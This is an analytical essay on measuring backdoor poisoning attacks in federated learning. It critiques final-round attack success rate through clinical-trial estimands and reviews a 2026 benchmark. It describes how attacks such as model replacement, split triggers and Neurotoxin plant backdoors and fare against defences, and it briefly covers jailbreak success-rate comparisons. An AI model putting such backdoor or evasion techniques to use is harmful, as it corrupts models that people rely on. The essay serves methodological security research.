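# Is final-round attack success rate a sound security metric? Clinical trial endpoints and the judging of poisoning attacks

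## Poisoning attacks, training rounds and attack success rate

A poisoning attack corrupts a machine-learning model during training, through the training data or through the updates that participants send to the model. Researchers mostly study these attacks in simulation: they train a model with some attackers among the contributors, then test how often it behaves as the attackers intended. This frequency is called the attack success rate (ASR), and many papers summarize an attack by the ASR of the model left after the last round of training. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) disputes this practice. Medical statisticians have long dealt with a similar problem, since a drug can look good or bad depending on what doctors measure and when.

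The dispute is about federated learning, a way of training one shared model on data that stays with its owners. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) proposed it for phones, which hold photographs and typed messages that people would rather not upload. Each phone (a "client") trains on its own data and sends a central server only the changes to the model. Google has used the method for its keyboard and Apple for Siri (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022, *Neurotoxin*).

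### One round of training

Chen and colleagues simulate 100 clients, 10 of which take part at a time. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, uses the same numbers for its main image task.

At the start of round $t$ the server holds a model $G_{t-1}$, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. The server picks 10 clients at random and sends each of them a copy. Every chosen client trains its copy on its own data, usually for several passes, adjusting the parameters step by step in the direction that reduces the model's errors. It then subtracts the model it received from the model it ended up with and sends back the difference, $\Delta_i$. The server averages the ten differences and adds the result to the old model:

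$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,\Delta_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{n_i}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_{10}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of training examples on client $i$. If all ten clients hold the same amount of data, each has a weight of one tenth. If one holds 300 examples and the other nine hold 100 each, the large client has a weight of 300/1,200, or one quarter, and the others have one twelfth each. The remaining 90 clients do not contribute to this round. The server then draws ten clients again, sends them $G_t$, and repeats the process.

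This is federated averaging, and its advantage is that it takes fewer rounds, because clients do a good deal of training before they report back. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a scheme in which clients report after every step. Dao and colleagues use a variant that gives every client the same weight regardless of how much data it has, so a dishonest client gains nothing by overstating the amount.

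A run is one complete training with one random seed. The seed determines, among other things, which clients the server draws in each round. Suppose an attacker controls 10 of the 100 clients, as in Dao and colleagues' experiments. The server draws an average of one of them per round, but in about a third of rounds it draws none, and in some others it draws two or three. Real systems draw the attacker's clients even less often. In the same benchmark's word-prediction task, the server draws 100 clients from 83,293 each round, so it draws any given client about once in 830 rounds on average.

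### Backdoors and untargeted attacks

By design, the server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check that an update came from honest training. Attackers exploit this in different ways depending on their goals.

An untargeted attack, often called a Byzantine attack, aims to make the model worse at everything or to keep it from converging. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a phone keyboard that works normally until someone types "people from New York", and then suggests "are rude". In image recognition, the trigger may be a small patch of pixels or something already in the scene. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that classifies every car with a racing stripe as a bird.

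Untargeted and backdoor attacks need different measures of success. An untargeted attacker tries to lower clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger, so the size of the drop measures the attack's success. A backdoor attacker tries to keep clean accuracy unchanged, because a sudden drop invites inspection. For backdoor attacks, researchers therefore need a second number, the attack success rate (ASR).

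Backdoors also tend to weaken once the attacker stops. Honest clients keep adjusting the parameters that the backdoor depends on, and nothing in their data favours preserving the planted values. Each further round of training on correctly labelled examples makes the backdoor less likely to survive.

Backdoors can fade quickly. In a word-prediction model that Zhang and colleagues trained on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor took 11 rounds to drop below 50% success and 24 to reach zero. The final success rate therefore depends heavily on which rounds the attacker takes part in (the attack window) and how much training follows. Dao and colleagues have attackers take part for 300 rounds after the model has finished learning its main task, then train it for another 300 rounds without them.

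### What attack success rate counts

To measure ASR, a tester takes held-out test inputs, adds the trigger to each, and counts how many the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Write $y$ for the true class of an input $x$, $y^*$ for the target class, and $f(x \oplus g)$ for the model's answer when the input carries the trigger $g$. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of test inputs with } y \neq y^* \text{ and } f(x \oplus g) = y^*}{\text{number of test inputs with } y \neq y^*}$$

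Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) use this definition in *SoK*, a review of attacks in which several clients cooperate. The condition $y \neq y^*$ matters because it excludes pictures that already belong to the target class. Suppose that the target class is "truck" and that the test set has ten classes of 1,000 pictures each. A perfect model that nobody has attacked ignores the trigger and labels all 1,000 trucks correctly. If the tester counts those pictures as successes, the ASR is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%, even though there was no attack. Excluding them gives 0 out of 9,000.

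How much harm the error does depends on the number of classes and on the strength of the attack. With $k$ balanced classes, and a model that still recognises every triggered input of the target class, the faulty figure is

$$\frac{1}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)\times \text{ASR}$$

With ten classes, a true ASR of 50% is measured as 55%, and a true ASR of 95% as 95.5%. The error is largest when the true ASR is low, so it mostly makes defences look worse. A defence that removes a backdoor completely still appears to let one attempt in ten through. With only two classes, as when a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the measured ASR cannot fall below 50%.

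In an August 2026 audit, Mazumdar and co-authors found this error in a supplied implementation. Other papers explicitly guard against it. For example, *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), which proposes a defence, calculates the attack success rate only on samples whose true label is not the target, and states that this is to avoid inflating the rate.

Even the correct formula rarely gives zero for an unattacked model, because some of the model's ordinary mistakes land on the target class. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) reports this background rate. One of its attacks uses no trigger and instead relabels training pictures of circles as donuts. The success rate is the share of ordinary circle pictures that the model then classifies as donuts. With no attack, the rate was 0.60%, or 3 pictures out of 500. With 31 of the 1,381 circle training pictures relabelled, it was still 0.60%. Without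 the no-attack figure, a reader might have wrongly credited the attack with three successes.

The background ASR can also be large. Dao and colleagues tested an attack called IBA, which fits its trigger to the model under attack. On a standard set of small photographs, they found an ASR of up to 60% before any poisoning, because the clean model already tended to classify images with the fitted trigger as the target class. ASR later reached 100%, but the poisoning may account for as little as 40 points of that.

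Two papers can also apply the same formula to different test images or triggers. Some experiments add the trigger to images from every class except the target, while others use images from only one source class, which is a narrower test. In some attacks, each malicious client trains on one piece of a larger trigger pattern, but testers normally measure ASR with the whole pattern. Lian and colleagues tested the pieces separately. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full pattern's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole pattern. A defender who tests only the full pattern may judge a model clean even though a single piece still works.

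Programming errors add to these problems. Dao and colleagues found that most attack code adds the trigger after the image has been preprocessed, although in real use the trigger would have to be in the image beforehand. They also report that Neurotoxin used the same data to train and test its backdoor. A later version of *BackFed* states that bugs in the official code of several attacks inflated their published results. A published ASR therefore deserves some suspicion, whichever round it comes from.

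### Which round to report

The server produces a new model every round, so a run yields a series of ASR values, and reporting a single number means choosing one of them. Final-round ASR is the value for the model after the last training round. Peak ASR is the highest value in any round.

An attack's success rate (ASR) can vary widely depending on when it is measured. In one of Dao and colleagues' experiments, the server took the median of the clients' updates instead of the average, and the attackers used a simple fixed pattern as the trigger. ASR peaked at 90.9% but averaged 59.5% over the last 30 rounds of the attack window. After the attackers left, it stayed above 50% for only six more rounds. A report on this attack could therefore justify a single figure near 90% or one below 50%.

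The example also shows that "final" is ambiguous. If the experimenter ends the run while the attackers are still active, the last round measures what they can achieve with constant reinforcement. If honest training continues for another 300 rounds, the last round measures how much of the backdoor remains without them. Lian and colleagues insist on distinguishing the two and use "persistence" only for the second. Twelve of the nineteen studies they reviewed report no measurement after honest-only rounds. In deployment there may be no last round, because, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, clients keep updating a federated model for as long as it is in use.

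Medicine has a standard way of limiting such choices. In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients by chance to a new treatment or to a control arm, which receives a placebo or the usual care. This makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their outcomes is evidence about the treatment and not about who received it. The investigators also name an endpoint in advance. The endpoint is the outcome at a stated time by which they will judge the treatment, such as survival at one year. In a poisoning experiment, an identical run without attackers can serve as the control arm, and final-round ASR is in effect the endpoint.

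Whether final-round attack success rate (ASR) is a good metric depends on what counts as a successful attack, and the founding papers differ on this. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for at least a single round, arguing that a security hole is dangerous even if someone patches it later. By that standard, the last round matters no more than any other. Zhang and colleagues worry about whether a backdoor survives until deployment, and if the last round's model is the one deployed, its ASR is close to what they want to know.

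## The 2026 benchmark that disputes the final-round number

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues argued that research on federated learning exaggerates the danger of poisoning. In their view, researchers give simulated attackers more access than real ones would get, make the clients too similar, and judge an attack by a single number from the end of training. To measure how much these choices matter, they built TFLlib, a software library that runs known attacks in an "ideal" and a "practical" version of federated learning.

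### Six attacks on six tasks

Each simulation has 100 clients, of which 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 are malicious. The server combines updates by federated averaging and uses no defence. Omitting a defence is close to common practice, since 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer no protection against poisoning.

| Dataset | Task | Type of model | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
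| CIFAR-10 | Sort small colour photographs into 10 classes | Convolutional network | 2,000 |
| FEMNIST | Recognise handwritten characters | Convolutional network | 2,000 |
| AG News | Sort news articles into 4 topics | Transformer | 500 |
| IMDB | Tell positive film reviews from negative ones | Transformer | 500 |
| Texas100 | Sort hospital records into 100 classes | Simple layered network | 500 |
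| Purchase100 | Classify shoppers by what they bought | Simple layered network | 500 |

All six attacks plant backdoors. Model replacement, or "Replace", scales up a malicious update until it dominates the average. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) gives each malicious client one piece of the trigger. EdgeCase uses rare inputs that honest clients are unlikely to hold, so honest training seldom corrects the planted answer. Neurotoxin hides the backdoor in parts of the model that honest training barely changes. In CerP, the malicious clients tune a trigger together while keeping their updates inconspicuous. A3FL keeps adjusting its trigger during training. CerP and A3FL ran only on the image tasks.

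In the ideal condition, clients have similar mixes of classes, equal computing power and reliable connections. In the practical condition, the mixes differ, slower devices train less, and some updates never reach the server. The mix of classes is controlled by a parameter of the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of dividing data unevenly. At infinity every client has the same mix, and lower values make the mixes more uneven. Chen and colleagues set the parameter to 0.9 for the practical condition, which is fairly mild compared with the 0.5 that Dao and colleagues used. The exception is FEMNIST, which keeps its natural division by writer even in the ideal condition.

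Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two conditions partly to random participation and to the small number of attackers. But as they describe the experiments, both conditions have the same shares of malicious clients, which the server draws at random, and only the differences between clients change. The comparison can therefore show that varied clients weaken attacks, but not how much earlier studies inflated their results by letting attackers into every round. It also changes data, devices and connections together, so it does not show which matters most.

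### How often attackers take part

Chen and colleagues support their case on participation with two calculations. One concerns attacks that need several malicious clients in the same round. They calculate that an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four among the ten drawn. The exact number is slightly lower, at 69, because the server cannot draw the same client twice in a round. Few real attackers could control that many clients.

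The other calculation concerns attacks that last several rounds. Each client has a one in ten chance of being in any given round, so the chance of taking part in five rounds running is $0.1^5$, or 0.001%. Chen and colleagues call this "almost impossible". But it is the chance for one particular client, and an attacker with ten clients does not care which of them the server draws. As Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, point out, the number of malicious clients in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution, the distribution for draws without replacement. With ten malicious clients, the chance that a round includes at least one is

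$$p = 1 - \binom{90}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10} \approx 1 - 0.33 = 0.67$$

and the chance of this happening in five given rounds is $p^5$, or about 13%. That is more than 13,000 times the published estimate. An attacker who is content with any five consecutive rounds does not have to wait long either. The average wait until the end of the first such streak is $(p^{-5}-1)/(1-p)$ rounds.

| Malicious clients in 100 | Chance of at least one in a round | Chance of at least one in each of five given rounds | Average wait for five in a row |
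|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% | about 111,000 rounds |
| 3 | 27% | 0.15% | about 900 rounds |
| 5 | 42% | 1.2% | about 135 rounds |
| 7 | 53% | 4.3% | about 48 rounds |
| 10 | 67% | 13% | about 19 rounds |

The published figure is correct at the low end of the benchmark's range but badly wrong at the high end. With ten malicious clients, a 500-round run would include many five-round attacks.

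It is also unclear how much an attacker needs to participate in consecutive rounds. Sun and colleagues compared attackers who appeared at regular intervals with attackers drawn at random by the server, keeping the average frequency the same. On handwritten digits from 3,383 people, the two did about equally well, with the regular attackers slightly ahead. However, those attackers scaled up their updates, so a single appearance could have a large effect. DBA depends more on timing because its pieces work best when they arrive together. Dao and colleagues found it considerably weaker than an ordinary fixed trigger under random draws, and stronger when they restored the synchronised participation that its inventors had assumed.

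The share of malicious clients is a more serious reason to question the word "practical". Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, note that Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of clients, and 10 million to control even 1%. At this scale, they consider 0.1% realistic for attackers who can only corrupt training data and 0.01% for those who can rewrite the updates themselves. A simulation with 100 clients cannot go below 1%. Sun and colleagues found that backdoors grew weaker as the share fell below that level, so even the practical condition probably overstates the risk to a large phone network.

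### Measures over the last tenth of training

Chen and colleagues replace final-round ASR with two numbers from the last 10% of rounds. If a run has $T$ rounds and its last tenth has $m$ rounds, then

$$\text{BSA} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}\text{ASR}_t, \qquad \text{BSV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}\left(\text{ASR}_t-\text{BSA}\right)^2}$$

BSA ("backdoor specificity accuracy") is the tail-mean ASR, averaged over the last 50 rounds of a 500-round run or the last 200 of a 2,000-round run. BSV ("backdoor specificity variance") measures how much ASR varies around that average. If ASR alternates between 60% and 100%, BSA is 80% and BSV is 20 percentage points. An attack that stays at 80% has the same BSA but a BSV of zero.

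Despite its name, BSV is a standard deviation, because its formula takes a square root. With ASR on a scale from 0 to 1, the variance in the example would be 0.04, so BSV is not directly comparable with a true variance from another paper. The published sums also include one round too many. In a 500-round run, they add 51 values and divide by 50, so an attack that always succeeds would score 102%. This is presumably a notation error, and the formulas above correct it.

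Averaging makes sense when attackers take part at random. If one client in 100 is malicious, there is a 35% chance that the server does not draw it in the last ten rounds. Final-round ASR then depends partly on how long ago the attacker last took part. An average over 50 or 200 rounds is much less sensitive to that timing.

Chen and colleagues measure damage to ordinary performance by the mean and spread of clean accuracy over the same rounds, which they call ACC and ACCV. ACCV, like BSV, is a standard deviation if they compute both the same way. For untargeted attacks, they subtract the attacked model's accuracy from that of a normally trained model. For backdoors, they report only the attacked model's accuracy, so readers can't tell how much accuracy was lost unless they also know how well the model does without an attack.

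Results from a related field show how misleading the level can be without a baseline. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which organisations, such as a health provider and an insurer, hold different facts about the same people. Two of its attacks, on different datasets, left clean accuracy at almost the same level, but one had lowered it by 3.5 points (from 43.9% to 40.4%) and the other by 22.4 points (from 62.9% to 40.5%).

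### Which attacks survived

Under ideal conditions, several attacks came close to a BSA of 100% on many datasets, and the number of malicious clients made little difference. In the practical condition, the results depended much more on the attack and the task. Several attacks still did well on CIFAR-10, IMDB and AG News. The differences were largest on the tabular data. On Texas100, EdgeCase remained effective at every share of malicious clients, while the BSA of DBA, Replace and Neurotoxin stayed low.

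Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack more successful. On Purchase100, DBA reached a high BSA at one share of malicious clients and did worse at others. At the share where it worked, the model's clean accuracy collapsed. Attack success alone would make this look like a strong backdoor, but the system's operator would probably notice the collapse. Chen and colleagues are more worried about attacks that combine high success with little loss of accuracy, such as EdgeCase on Texas100 and the stronger attacks on the two text datasets.

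BSV was often large even when BSA was competitive, especially on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and the tabular data. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that researchers should report effectiveness, stability and utility loss together. They add that final-round ASR alone "systematically" overstates practical risk and can reverse the ranking of attacks.

The finding that success varies by dataset looks solid, because Zhao and colleagues found the same thing. One attack they tested succeeded 99% of the time on one dataset and 7% on another. They too recommend checking stability across epochs and random seeds, rather than testing only the final model. But their study does not show that final-round ASR is biased upwards, and there is less evidence for that part of the argument.

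### The missing comparison with the final round

Chen and colleagues present their results as curves, without tables of values, so a reader can see whether an attack did well or badly but not by exactly how much. More importantly, the curves show BSA, BSV, clean accuracy and its spread, but not final-round ASR. The claim that the final round overstates an attack therefore rests on the inference that if success swings from round to round, the last value may be unrepresentative. That inference is reasonable, but the last value could just as well be too low.

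For each attack, Dao and colleagues report the mean ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack window and the peak ASR. The last round's ASR cannot exceed the peak, so it can overstate the mean by at most the gap between the two figures. With plain averaging, random draws and 10% malicious clients, the largest gap on CIFAR-10 was 12.3 points, for a fixed trigger pattern with a mean of 58.2% and a peak of 70.5%. The largest gap on FEMNIST was 2.7 points. The five attacks ranked in the same order by mean and by peak.

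The gap could be very large with defences in place. Under the robust learning rate defence, an edge-case attack's success rate averaged 2.8% over the last 30 rounds and peaked at 100%. By omitting defences, Chen and colleagues may have missed the conditions in which a single round's result is most misleading. However, Dao and colleagues did not simulate slow devices or lost updates, which might widen the gap under plain averaging.

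DBA's odd result on Purchase100 does not settle the matter either. Its success spikes within a narrow range of malicious-client shares, which Chen and colleagues cite as a reason to distrust peak and final-round ASR. But the share of malicious clients is like a drug's dose, and a result that depends on dose does not show when to measure. The spike also appears in BSA, which averages over the last tenth of training, so averaging over time cannot remove it. The remedy is to test several malicious shares and report them all, as the benchmark does.

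BSA also doesn't show that a backdoor lasts. Chen and colleagues write that practical attackers want durable influence, but they don't describe the attackers leaving at any point, so the last 10% of rounds may include new poisoning.

### Unreported settings and missing results

Chen and colleagues don't report the exact trigger patterns, the target classes, the share of poisoned examples on each malicious client or the factors by which attackers scale their updates. Without the scaling factors, the results for Replace are hard to interpret. The benchmark's rules forbid scaling because it damages clean accuracy, but Replace works by scaling. Either the experiment broke those rules, or it ran Replace without scaling, in which case the poor results on the tabular data are weak evidence of how the attack performs as designed.

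The other settings can matter just as much. Zhao and colleagues found that nearly all the attacks they tested on a satellite-image dataset worked best when the target was the most common class. Dao and colleagues found that A3FL's official code let poisoned images take values from -2 to 2, although the valid range is 0 to 1, and that fixing this made the attack significantly weaker. In experiments by Lian and colleagues on small images, a trigger split among four clients did up to 56 points worse than the complete trigger when malicious clients made two passes over their data, but as well or better when they made six. DBA's low scores on Texas100 may therefore reflect the attack, the task or the tuning.

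EdgeCase uses unusual inputs, while DBA adds a pattern to ordinary ones, so their ASRs come from different kinds of test. It is hard to say how much of EdgeCase's lead on Texas100 comes from the attack and how much from the choice of hospital records without knowing which records counted as unusual.

Chen and colleagues also do not state how many runs lie behind each point. This matters for DBA because split triggers tend to either take hold or fail. Of the 60 models that Lian and colleagues trained with split triggers, 17 ended the attack window with an ASR below 80%, compared with 3 of the 60 trained with complete triggers. If each point on the Purchase100 curve comes from one run, DBA's spike could be due to chance in the random seed.

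Finally, the results cover only backdoors, although the argument is about poisoning in general. TFLlib also includes untargeted attacks and metrics for them, but Chen and colleagues omitted those results as incomplete. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already tested such attacks, also with plain averaging, at the much lower malicious shares they consider realistic. When 0.1% of clients had corrupted data, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. They take results like this as a sign that federated learning is highly robust in practice, which fits the view that idealised experiments exaggerate the threat. But that conclusion is hard to reconcile with their result on FEMNIST, where accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of clients sent malicious updates.

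## What a clinical endpoint must specify, and what attack success rate leaves open

A drug trial is hard to interpret if its report omits the dose, the number of patients or what happened to those who stopped taking the drug. The settings missing from Chen and colleagues' benchmark leave similar gaps. Drug regulators have a standard list of what a trial must specify, and most of it also applies to poisoning experiments.

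### Endpoint and estimand

An endpoint, such as body weight after 68 weeks, is one part of an estimand, the exact quantity a trial sets out to estimate. The estimand also specifies which patients the result should apply to, which treatments the trial compares, and how to count people who depart from the plan.

The usual reference is a guideline from the ICH, an international council that harmonises drug regulators' rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it as non-binding guidance. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2021) distinguishes the estimand from the estimator (the method of analysis) and the estimate (the number that method produces). More patients make the estimate more precise, but that does not help if the estimand is the wrong quantity to measure.

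A trial can specify its endpoint without specifying its estimand, the precise treatment effect it aims to estimate. *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* makes this point about CONSORT, the main reporting standard for randomised trials, which requires authors to specify the outcome measure. Two teams can weigh the same patients on the same day and estimate different effects because one leaves out everyone who switched to another drug.

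### Five attributes of a weight-loss trial

The guideline defines an estimand by five attributes: the treatment, the population, the variable, the handling of intercurrent events and the population-level summary. STEP 1, a trial of the weight-loss drug semaglutide, illustrates each one. *Instrumental Variable Methods to Target Hypothetical Estimands With Longitudinal Repeated Measures Data* uses this trial as its example.

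The treatment was a weekly injection of 2.4 mg of semaglutide, compared with a sham injection. Both groups also received a lifestyle programme. The population was adults with a body mass index above 30, or above 27 if they had related illnesses, of whom 1,961 took part. The variable, the guideline's word for the endpoint, was each person's change in body weight between the start and week 68. The population-level summary was the mean change in each group.

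Intercurrent events, such as stopping treatment, happen after treatment starts and change what a later measurement means or make it impossible. By week 68, about 26% of the semaglutide group and 31% of the placebo group had stopped treatment at least once. Someone who stopped in week 20 can still be weighed in week 68, and the investigators have to decide whether to count that weight.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that people who stay on semaglutide lose 15 kg and those who stop end up 5 kg lighter, while the corresponding losses on placebo are 3 kg and 1 kg. Under what the FDA calls a treatment-policy strategy, everyone's final weight counts, whether or not they stopped. The effect is then

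$$(0.74\times 15 + 0.26\times 5) - (0.69\times 3 + 0.31\times 1) \approx 12.4 - 2.4 = 10 \text{ kg}$$

Under a hypothetical strategy, the investigators ask how much weight people would have lost if nobody had stopped. If those who stopped would have done as well as those who continued, the answer is 15 − 3 = 12 kg. This is a strong assumption, since people may stop when a drug is not working for them. Both figures are legitimate. A health service deciding whether to pay for the drug probably wants the first, and a patient who expects to keep up the injections may care more about the second.

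The guideline describes three other strategies. A composite strategy builds the event into the endpoint, for example by counting anyone who stops because of side effects as a treatment failure. A while-on-treatment strategy uses measurements only up to the event. A principal-stratum strategy limits the question to people who would tolerate the drug if they received it. These people are hard to identify, and the FDA warns against simply comparing those who stayed on the drug with those who stayed on placebo. The two groups may contain different kinds of people, so the comparison loses the benefit of randomisation.

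The choice matters most when an event is more common in one group. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* reports that in PIONEER-1, a trial of semaglutide for diabetes, 19.7% of placebo patients took additional glucose-lowering drugs, compared with 4.0% on the highest dose of semaglutide. If the analysis includes everyone's blood sugar, even after they took additional drugs, it compares semaglutide with a mixture of placebo and other working drugs. This probably makes semaglutide look weaker than it would against placebo alone. Investigators can also report two estimands. For a later trial in the same series, *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide vs sitagliptin* gives one result regardless of whether patients stopped treatment or took extra medication, and another that uses only the period before either happened.

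### Choosing the endpoint before seeing the data

Most trials measure many outcomes. The primary endpoint is the one that matters most to patients, doctors and others who will use the result, and investigators normally use it to calculate how many patients they need. The other planned outcomes are secondary. If investigators could pick the primary endpoint after seeing the results, even a useless drug would often look effective. With 12 independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which usually lowers this chance but does not eliminate it.

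In medicine, investigators address this by entering the trial and its endpoints in a public register before they assign any patients. Since 2004, a committee of leading journal editors has had a policy of considering only trials registered before the first patient enrolled.

Compliance is poor. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, comparing each report with the trial's protocol or, if there was none, its registry entry.

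| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes reported correctly | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| Trials that needed a correction letter | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Correction letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

All five journals endorsed CONSORT, yet two rejected every letter. The audit counted a change as correct reporting if the investigators declared it, and it did not examine whether undeclared changes would harm patients. The 87% therefore measures undisclosed discrepancies, and the share of trials with misleading conclusions may be much lower. But Goldacre and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which switching favoured statistically significant results in half of the assessable trials. One of the most common discrepancies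 in that review was a change in when investigators measured an outcome, which is comparable to reporting attack success from a different round.

The current reporting rules are stricter about this. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) asks trial authors to give the registration date, say where to find the protocol and analysis plan, and explain any outcome or analysis they added later. For every outcome, authors must specify the measurement, how they turn it into a value for each patient, how they combine those values, and the time point. They must then report the result for each group and the difference between groups. In an example from the companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, investigators might measure blood pressure after 2, 4 and 12 weeks but name the mean at 12 weeks as the outcome they will analyse. Authors who used estimands to design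 the trial should report them, but CONSORT does not require trials to use them.

A poisoning paper could easily specify its outcomes this fully. Registering them in advance would be less effective than in clinical trials, because a simulation is quick to repeat. A drug company cannot secretly treat 2,000 patients for 68 weeks and then register the trial, but a researcher can train a model overnight, see which round looks best, and then register that round. Publishing the ASR for every round would be a better safeguard, since readers could then see what any other choice of round would have given.

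### The five attributes of final-round ASR

A poisoning experiment usually resembles a drug trial in which each run is a patient. Write $Y_{r,T}(a)$ for the ASR after the last round, $T$, of run $r$ when the attackers follow plan $a$, and $Y_{r,T}(0)$ for the ASR of the same run without poisoning. A complete estimand might be

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\,Y_{r,T}(a) - Y_{r,T}(0)\,\right]$$

where the average covers all the runs to which the result should apply. Simulation has an advantage here. A patient receives either the drug or the placebo, but a researcher can train the same model twice from the same seed, once with attackers and once without. The phrase "final-round ASR" covers only a small part of this formula.

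| Attribute | Meaning in a poisoning experiment | What "final-round ASR" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The attack, the share of malicious clients, their schedule, and the comparison run | The schedule, any scaling of updates, and whether there is a comparison run |
| Population | The tasks, data divisions and random seeds to which the result should apply | Which runs, and how many |
| Variable | The ASR after round $T$ | How many rounds $T$ is, and how long ago the attackers left |
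| Intercurrent events | Rounds without an attacker, rejected or lost updates, restarts | How to count any of them |
| Summary | The mean, median or worst result across runs | Which of these, if there is more than one run |

The attack schedule can decide the result. Dao and colleagues found three schedules in the literature: the attacker takes part in a single round with a scaled-up update, at fixed intervals, or in every round of the attack window. They tested the single-round attack and a version in which the server draws attackers at random over 300 rounds. The figures below are averages over 30 rounds for a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10.

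| How the server combines updates | ASR, random draws over 300 rounds | ASR, one round with scaled updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Trimmed mean, which discards extreme values | 82.6% | 0.8% |

Krum looks like the better defence under one schedule and trimmed mean under the other. The single-round attack also scales its updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. Still, someone who knew only the trigger, the defence and the ASR could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

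The population varies just as much. Dao and colleagues found studies that divided data among clients very unevenly (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2) and others that divided it much more evenly (0.9). Some studies gave all the malicious clients the same data, which Dao and colleagues found greatly affects attacks such as Neurotoxin. Two papers can therefore both report a final-round ASR on CIFAR-10 but measure it in quite different federations.

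The FDA warns that a difference in how long investigators observe each group can be mistaken for a treatment effect. Comparisons of final-round ASR can have the same problem when one experiment ends after 50 rounds and another after 2,000. *Federated Art Chase* also tested a backdoor triggered by a small white pattern on sketches. With half the clients malicious, ASR rose from 27.3% at round 40 to 31.3% at round 50, when training ended. Because ASR was still rising, the final figure depends on when the experimenters chose to stop.

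#### When the server does not draw the attacker

Intercurrent events are probably the biggest gap. Take the word-prediction task in Dao and colleagues' benchmark, where the server draws 100 of 83,293 clients each round, and suppose that an attacker controls one of them. The chance that the server never draws this client in 300 rounds is

$$\left(1 - \frac{100}{83{,}293}\right)^{300} \approx 0.70$$

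If the attack worked perfectly whenever the client took part and never faded, its mean ASR would be about 30% across all runs and 100% across the runs in which the client took part. The 30% corresponds to a treatment-policy strategy and describes the risk to the system's operator, while the 100% describes the attack itself. An experiment that forces the attacker into every round measures a hypothetical case in which the server always draws the attacker.

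Leaving out the runs in which the attacker was never selected is less risky than leaving patients out of a trial. Patients often stop taking a drug because of its effects, but a server that picks clients at random does so regardless of what they send, so the excluded runs differ from the others only by chance. This is no longer true once the server filters updates. Multi-Krum, a defence that excludes the most suspicious updates, caught 83% of the malicious ones in Dao and colleagues' fixed-trigger test. Which malicious updates get through depends on the attack, so an ASR based only on rounds in which one survived would overstate the success of attacks that the defence usually stops.

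Training can also stop and start again. The server might crash and resume from a saved copy, or the operator might notice a fall in accuracy and restore a model from before the attack. In the second case, the backdoor disappears and the researcher has to decide whether the attack failed or the run does not count. A composite strategy would count it as a failure, just as it counts a patient who stops treatment because of side effects. By that rule, DBA's one success on Purchase100, where clean accuracy collapsed, might count as zero. Neither the tail mean that Chen and colleagues propose nor the 30-round average that Dao and colleagues use includes a rule for restarts.

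The FDA asks investigators to report the number and timing of intercurrent events in each group. The equivalent for a poisoning experiment would be a list of the rounds in which malicious clients took part, which the simulation software can record automatically.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in research on jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so that a chatbot complies with a request it should refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, their position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that comparisons of ASR often fail to support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

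They treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability that depends on a threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including resources and knowledge. If any of these changes, the ASR estimates a different probability. Two ASRs are then comparable if they meet two conditions:

- Conceptual coherence: the underlying probabilities are ones that it makes sense to compare.
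- Measurement validity: each ASR accurately measures its own probability.

To illustrate the first condition, Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment. This comparison could not show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part. They argue that similar mismatches are common in jailbreaking research. In one comparison, by Huang and co-authors, one method had an ASR of 89% and another had 31%, but the first had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one.

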